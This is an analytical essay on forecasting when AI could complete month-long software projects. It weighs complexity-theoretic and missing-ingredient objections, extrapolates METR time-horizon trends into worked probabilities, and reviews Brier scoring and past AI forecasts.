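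The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to produce a program from the samples and then test that program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

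Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They think this also applies to single capacities such as language, and that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that D changes meaning during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A learner that handles human behaviour might fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem only shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. For example, no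 feasible method can learn to reverse a good cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data on purpose.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people see contain objects and edges instead of random dots. We can build methods that exploit this structure, as convolutional networks do with images. Guerzhoy compares overlooking such structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are, even though many puzzles of that type have a special form that makes them easy.

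He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Every step stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test of the 2010s, yet neural networks learned to classify those pictures in 2012. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about how difficulty grows. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. The proof would also rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy for images of any size.

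Evidence from language models also contradicts the claim that today's systems fail to clear the theorem's very low bar, at least for writing code. OpenAI's figures for unseen code imply that one of its 2026 models would match the token actually written at least 47% of the time if it picked each token according to its own probabilities. A model chooses among about 100,000 tokens or more, so even if a hundred of them were acceptable, a random pick would be one of them only around 0.1% of the time. This evidence doesn't refute the theorem itself, which is about growing n.

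Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and would often use pen and paper to do this, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. A successful repair would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it, in particular, is hard to learn.

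Even a repaired proof might not apply to month-long software projects. The theorem is about imitating people, but a client wants software that works, whether or not a person would have written it that way. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, and AlphaZero used it to become stronger than any human at Go without studying human games.

It is also unclear what would refute the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Stricter tests do often reveal failures that casual ones miss, but if every success only shows that the test was too easy, no result could count against their conclusion. Their forecast would be more useful if they named a test that they predict no system will pass by 2035.

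*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they name, such as problems that no computer can solve or patterns that no learner can pick up. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proofs, because either cognitive science isn't developed enough to supply the premises or the mathematics covers only the worst case. Formalizing them still helps because it exposes their assumptions, as the two meanings of D illustrate.

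### The missing ingredient

Three prominent critics think language models lack something essential, but disagree about what. LeCun says they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, emphasizes continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it, so nothing it does for one customer changes how it works for the next.

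Unlike the intractability proof, these claims are compatible with human intelligence, since people have the ingredient that neural networks supposedly lack. But they are hard to test until someone says what having the ingredient would involve. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the view that a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions. Language models can answer many of these, including LeCun's own question about the object on the table. If LeCun means something more demanding, he needs to name a task that requires it.

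The version about symbols is harder to apply to the systems that companies build. Coding agents run programs, search files and call proof checkers, all of which work by explicit rules. In July 2025 Marcus himself argued that models with such tools had vindicated his approach. He may be right, but if so, "language models alone won't be enough" no longer implies that AI companies' products won't be enough.

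The lack of continual learning is probably the most serious candidate for a barrier to month-long projects. The gap that METR found between outside contractors and a project's own maintainers gives some idea of how much familiarity with the code helps. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but nobody knows how far this replaces learning. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over Steven Byrnes's view that training by imitation can't produce a true continual learner. One thought the obstacle was mainly economic, because companies release new models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. Another pointed out that an agent would also have to learn quickly. A person may need to see a task five or ten times, and an agent that needed a hundred times as many demonstrations would be useless as a colleague.

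Developers could test this by giving agents and engineers the same unfamiliar code for a month and recording how often each group makes serious mistakes in the first and fourth weeks. If the engineers improve and the agents don't, the missing ingredient matters at this level. If agents with notes improve about as much as the engineers, the ingredient doesn't matter at this level, regardless of what happens inside the network.

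In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that if the critics are right and present methods will never be enough, how far off AGI is depends on how big the missing discovery is and how often discoveries of that size occur. He is replying to the common conclusion that AGI must then be far off. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017. He reads LeCun as looking for something new within deep learning, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else.

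Alexander then applies Lindy's rule. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. For an advance as important as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years. By Gott's formula, there is a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within about five.

He expects little delay after the discovery. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. He also thinks that AI companies have little reason to pursue other designs while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the ideas they already have, and one of these would continue progress from where the old method stopped.

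This is a good answer to people who put AGI safely beyond 2050, but a weaker one for nearer dates. With about two years left until the end of 2028, the same formula gives an 18% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by then, and an 11% chance of one as big as deep learning. By 2045, those chances rise to 68% and 54%. Not every such advance would supply the missing ingredient, and developers would still have to build and train the system. Anyone who accepts that AI needs a discovery of this size to do month-long projects should therefore give a low probability to its doing them by the end of 2028.

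The size of the discovery matters as much as the date. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the step-by-step reasoning that models learned in 2024. If continual learning is an advance of that size, Lindy's rule gives even odds that it will arrive within two years. The rule can't determine how large an advance continual learning is, and all the objections to using the rule to forecast how long trends last apply here too.

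His prediction that scaling will simply resume is also less certain than he makes it sound. The prediction fits the arrival of reasoning models during the apparent plateau of 2024. But a system that learns from video or from a robot's experience might need data that nobody has collected and chips designed for a different kind of calculation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers working on world models, pure reinforcement learning and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Their investment makes a discovery more likely, and their first results will show how well a new design can use existing hardware.

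### Seeing no barrier

When arguments that name a barrier fail, optimists often conclude that no barrier exists. The strength of that inference depends on whether anyone would have noticed a barrier if one existed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some unknown barrier prevents AI from completing month-long projects. If a search that would detect a real barrier 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability drops to 9%. If the search would detect a real barrier only 20% of the time, the probability drops to 44%. Someone who has merely thought about the question and found no barrier is closer to the second case.

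METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic used internal data but covered only one company and the following twelve months. Nobody can do a comparable search for the systems of 2035, because they haven't been built yet. Carlini still expects a limit because engineers have often discovered limits only by reaching them.

The argument that progress will continue because we see no barrier would also have led us to expect things that haven't happened. No law of physics forbids a fusion power station, and fusion powers the Sun. Researchers have pursued fusion power since the 1950s, yet no power station sells electricity from it. The brain likewise shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that present methods will produce it or how long it will take.

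Carlini asks who has the burden of proof. Normally it falls on whoever claims to be able to build a machine that does everything people do. But when a trend has held while training compute grew a millionfold, he wonders whether someone who doubts it will hold for the next thousandfold increase should have to explain why. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, because both sides are giving a probability and should be able to say what would change it.

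Carlini did this for the optimistic case in March 2025, when he wrote that he would become much more sceptical of rapid self-improvement if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. Optimists who expect AI to complete month-long projects could make a similar commitment. If the best 50% horizon is about 40 hours now and doubles every 110 days, it should pass 80 hours early in 2027. If METR tested the leading models at the end of 2027 and still found them below 80 hours, even though companies had spent as much on compute as they planned, these optimists would have to take seriously a barrier that nobody had named.

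## Combining the arguments into a probability and scoring it

A forecaster can give a probability without first deciding who is right about AI progress. Someone who trusts the trend, someone who expects money or chips to run short, and someone who expects a barrier can all use the same calculation with different numbers. They can then see which numbers they disagree about and how much the disagreement changes the probability.

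### A work-month, starting from 16 hours

Take the question of when a model will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The calculation starts from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May 2026. The distance is

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings

This takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, so the model arrives in summer 2027, or about 24 months if it doubles every seven, so the model arrives in spring 2028. Counting doublings assumes that each one is equally hard. Fithian found this roughly true for tasks longer than half an hour, but nobody has tested it on tasks that take a month.

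Three cases cover the main positions. The weights are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

- The trend continues (60%). The doubling time lies between four and seven months, with every value equally likely.
- Scarcer inputs slow it (30%). The average doubling time lies between 7 and 14 months, again with every value equally likely.
- It breaks (10%). The horizon levels off below 167 hours, because of a technical barrier or because governments stop development.

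Lindy's rule gives a trend that began in early 2024 a 58% chance of lasting until the end of 2028, and one that began in 2019 a 78% chance. The 60% estimate is close to the lower figure because money and chips could run short in 2027 or 2028.

To reach 167 hours by 31 December 2028, the horizon has to double at least every 9.4 months on average. It always does so in the first case and never in the third. In the second, the chance is (9.4 − 7)/(14 − 7), or 34%. The combined probability is

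0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.34 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.70

To meet a deadline of the end of 2027, the horizon has to double every 5.8 months. The chance of that is 61% in the first case and zero in the others, or 37% overall. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 37% | 70% |
| A continuing trend doubles every 4 months | 60% | 70% |
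| A continuing trend doubles every 7 months | 0% | 70% |
| A slowed trend doubles every 10 to 20 months | 37% | 60% |
| Weights of 40%, 30% and 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Start from 40 hours in September 2026 | 63% | 88% |

People argue most about the doubling time. It determines the forecast for 2027, but any value between four and seven months gives the same forecast for 2028. The 2028 forecast depends more on the starting value and the probability assigned to a break in the trend.

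The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than the number needed to reach 167 hours. METR (2026) warns that its results have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve more of the tasks. The 40-hour figure in the last row comes from press reports and a newer set of tasks.

If the forecast requires METR to publish the figure, the probability also depends on whether METR publishes it in time. METR says it may take some time to measure a new model, or may skip it. If the chance of publication in time is 90%, multiplying by it lowers the 70% to 63%.

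### From the benchmark to the job

The 70% applies to METR's tasks. If real projects are harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, a model needs a longer measured horizon before it can do a month (167 hours) of real work. If the horizon must be 3 times as long, for example, it needs to be 501 hours.

The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks suggest a gap of about 18 at 50% success. Some of that may come from counting human time differently, so the true gap could be much smaller. With the original weights, the chance by the end of 2028 is 70% if there is no gap, 48% if the gap is 3 and 4% if it is 18. If these three cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 41%.

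Changing this number can move the answer from 70% to 4%, which is further than any change in the table moves it, and it is the least well measured of the numbers. There are good reasons not to assume it away. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

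The 41% also refers to projects on which the model succeeds half the time. A client who needs it to succeed eight times out of ten should expect to wait longer.

### What "burden of proof" can mean

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. It is fair to ask them for a reason, but if they have none, we can't infer from that how likely progress is to stop.

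Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a good example. By 1995 the trend had already lasted decades, and anyone who expected it to end within a year or two needed to explain why. But it had to end eventually, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and physicists could estimate roughly when that limit would matter. The trend also had unusual support. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's view that it became more or less self-fulfilling, because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The right starting probability depended on facts like these, not on a rule about who has to argue first.

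A more useful version of the burden applies to both sides. Anyone whose estimate has changed a lot should be able to say what changed it. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI within ten years a 2% chance in 2016 and gives it 50% today. The odds have risen from 1:49 to 1:1, so to justify the change, the evidence since then must be 49 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far away. Progress in programming and mathematics could justify part of that change, but it justifies less if, as some sceptics conclude, these tasks need less general intelligence than people had thought. A sceptic who still says 2% has to explain why the results of the past ten years were about as likely on their view as on the optimist's.

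Other people think the burden of proof depends on how bad a mistake would be. They would say that someone who wants to invest their savings in AI companies should demand evidence that progress will continue, while a government worried about a catastrophe should demand evidence that it will stop. This is reasonable advice about what to do, but it doesn't change how likely progress is to continue. Similarly, courts require more certainty for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages because a wrongful conviction is worse, but the higher standard doesn't make the defendant any less likely to be guilty.

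We can calculate how probable an outcome has to be to justify acting. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a government could spend $10 million on a plan that would prevent $1 billion in damage if AI can do month-long projects by the end of 2028. The plan is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A software company that stops hiring engineers might save $2 million if AI can do their work by then, and lose $8 million if it can't. It should stop hiring only if the probability is above 80%. A forecast of 41% therefore supports the plan but not the hiring freeze.

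Sarma and colleagues make the same point about defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. People make mistakes when they confuse how likely a disaster is with whether to prepare for it. They either raise their probability because the disaster would be terrible, or treat "probably not" as a reason to do nothing.

### The Brier score

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

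score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2028 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

The score rewards people for saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes 70% and says so, they expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they expect a worse 0.30.

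A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who recklessly says 99% will score better than someone who carefully says 70% whenever the event happens. Forecasters therefore average the score over many questions. AGI hasn't arrived and no forecast of its date has come true, so there are no scores to average. Sarma and colleagues add that people who forecast next year's benchmark scores well may still be bad at forecasting AGI.

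### How AI forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, for probabilities on a wide range of questions. By mid-2025 it could check four questions about AI, three on benchmarks and one on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. For the gold medal by 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%, which give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

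The specialists did better on AI, but across all the tournament's subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants mixed trends, causal arguments and intuition, so we can't tell from their scores which of these works best.

The Olympiad also tested a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects technology to improve fairly smoothly, and in 2021 a gold medal looked far above the trend. Yudkowsky trusts such trends less and thought a jump more likely. By early 2022, Christiano had put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. AI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But at those figures he had given the result only twice the probability Christiano had, and both had thought it would probably not happen. Someone who had considered their two views of AI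 equally plausible beforehand should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about two to one.

Trend forecasts have also been too low since then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later she considered 24 hours much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that when Astra must answer without writing out its reasoning, its time horizon passes the level predicted for 2028 more than a year early. This estimate is rough because Astra solves so many of the tasks.

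Forecasts for 2025 that relied on a specific reason to expect faster progress were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers did scale it up, but progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate. According to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a thread by tdo (2025), the scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best model was at 75%. Another commenter there read a four-hour 80% horizon for the end of 2025 off the scenario's accelerating curve.

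| Forecast | Kind of reasoning | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, early 2022 | Smooth trend | Under 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | 24 hours by end of 2026 (15 to 40) | About 40 hours by September, in press reports |
| Horizon without written reasoning, 2026 | Trend | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |
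| Fast progress in 2025, as Greenblatt describes it | Cause (reinforcement learning) | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Cause (accelerating curve) | 80% horizon of 4 hours by end of 2025 | 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 |

This is weak evidence that trends make people too cautious and causal stories make them too bold. The two trend forecasts from 2026 missed the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one observation than two. The causal forecasts covered 2025, before that burst.

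How accurate AI 2027 looks also depends on what you measure. The AI 2027 team graded its own forecast and found events moving at roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the predicted pace. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times the one OpenAI's agents achieve on real work. But thezvi notes that the doubling in research pace METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

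The table's five questions are far too few to rank the methods, and I chose them partly because people had written about them. Suppose two methods have average Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.25, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. We would need (2 × 0.3/0.05)² = 144 independent questions for the gap to equal two standard errors.

Forecasts of AGI dates can't be scored yet, but we can see how they have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Such large shifts mean the earlier forecasters missed something important, although they don't show that the new forecasts are right. A forecaster who expects next year's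 evidence to bring the date closer should move it now.

Older predictions are no more encouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting deserves more weight.

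### What should change people's minds

Forecasters should decide in advance how far a given result would move their probabilities. Take a best 50% horizon that is still below 80 hours at the end of 2027. In the calculation above, a continuing trend would have reached at least 113 hours by then, so a result below 80 would require a measurement error. Suppose the chance of such a result is 10% if the trend has continued, 80% if scarcer inputs have slowed it and 90% if it has broken. Multiplying these by the weights gives

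0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

These add up to 0.39. Dividing each by the total gives new weights of 15%, 62% and 23%. The result would be strong evidence against a continuing trend but weak evidence about whether progress had slowed or broken off. A slowdown would go from three times as likely as a break to about 2.7 times as likely.

The thresholds below are suggestions, except for the one on automated research, which Sarma and colleagues propose as a reason to revise long timelines. Another reason they list is AI completing several-week software projects unaided.

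| Observation by the end of 2027 | Who should change their forecast |
|---|---|
| The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 7 points in a year, half its recent rate | People who expect the trend to continue |
| OpenAI's agents still succeed at under 45% of research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 35% in October 2026 | People who expect benchmark gains to carry over to real work |
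| The same agents succeed at over 70% of those tasks | People who think the gains are confined to benchmarks |
| METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours | People who expect a break or a sharp slowdown |
| Engineers accept eight out of ten month-long projects that AI did unaided | People who think present methods lack an essential ingredient |
| AI largely automates more than half of AI research | People with long timelines |
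| Anthropic's pace is still about twice its old rate | People who expect AI research to speed itself up without limit |
| Anthropic's pace is more than four times its old rate | People who think the speed-up of 2026 was a one-off |

The two observations about Anthropic will need better evidence than outsiders have now. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. A second assessment by the same method would help, because errors that affect both equally would largely cancel out when comparing them.
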